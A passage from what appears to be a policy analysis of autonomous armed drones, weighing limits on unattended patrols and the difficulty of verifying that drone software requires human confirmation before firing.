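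Another option is to keep the narrow definition and limit unattended operation directly, for example by requiring a commander to renew every patrol after two days. Manufacturers and armies could object that a drone that cannot fire harms nobody while it watches, and that shorter patrols mean more launches and more operators tempted to approve a strike before time runs out. This objection is somewhat persuasive when the road is well studied and the person answering the drone's call has good current information. It is weaker in the case of the electricity company's lorry, because a renewal on the second day would have given the commander a reason to ask who was working on the road.

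Any rule that depends on whether a drone can fire without a human's confirmation also needs someone to check the drone's software. Türkiye said in a September statement that nothing in the report should require states to share source code. Other governments would then have to take an army's word that its drones always need confirmation before firing.
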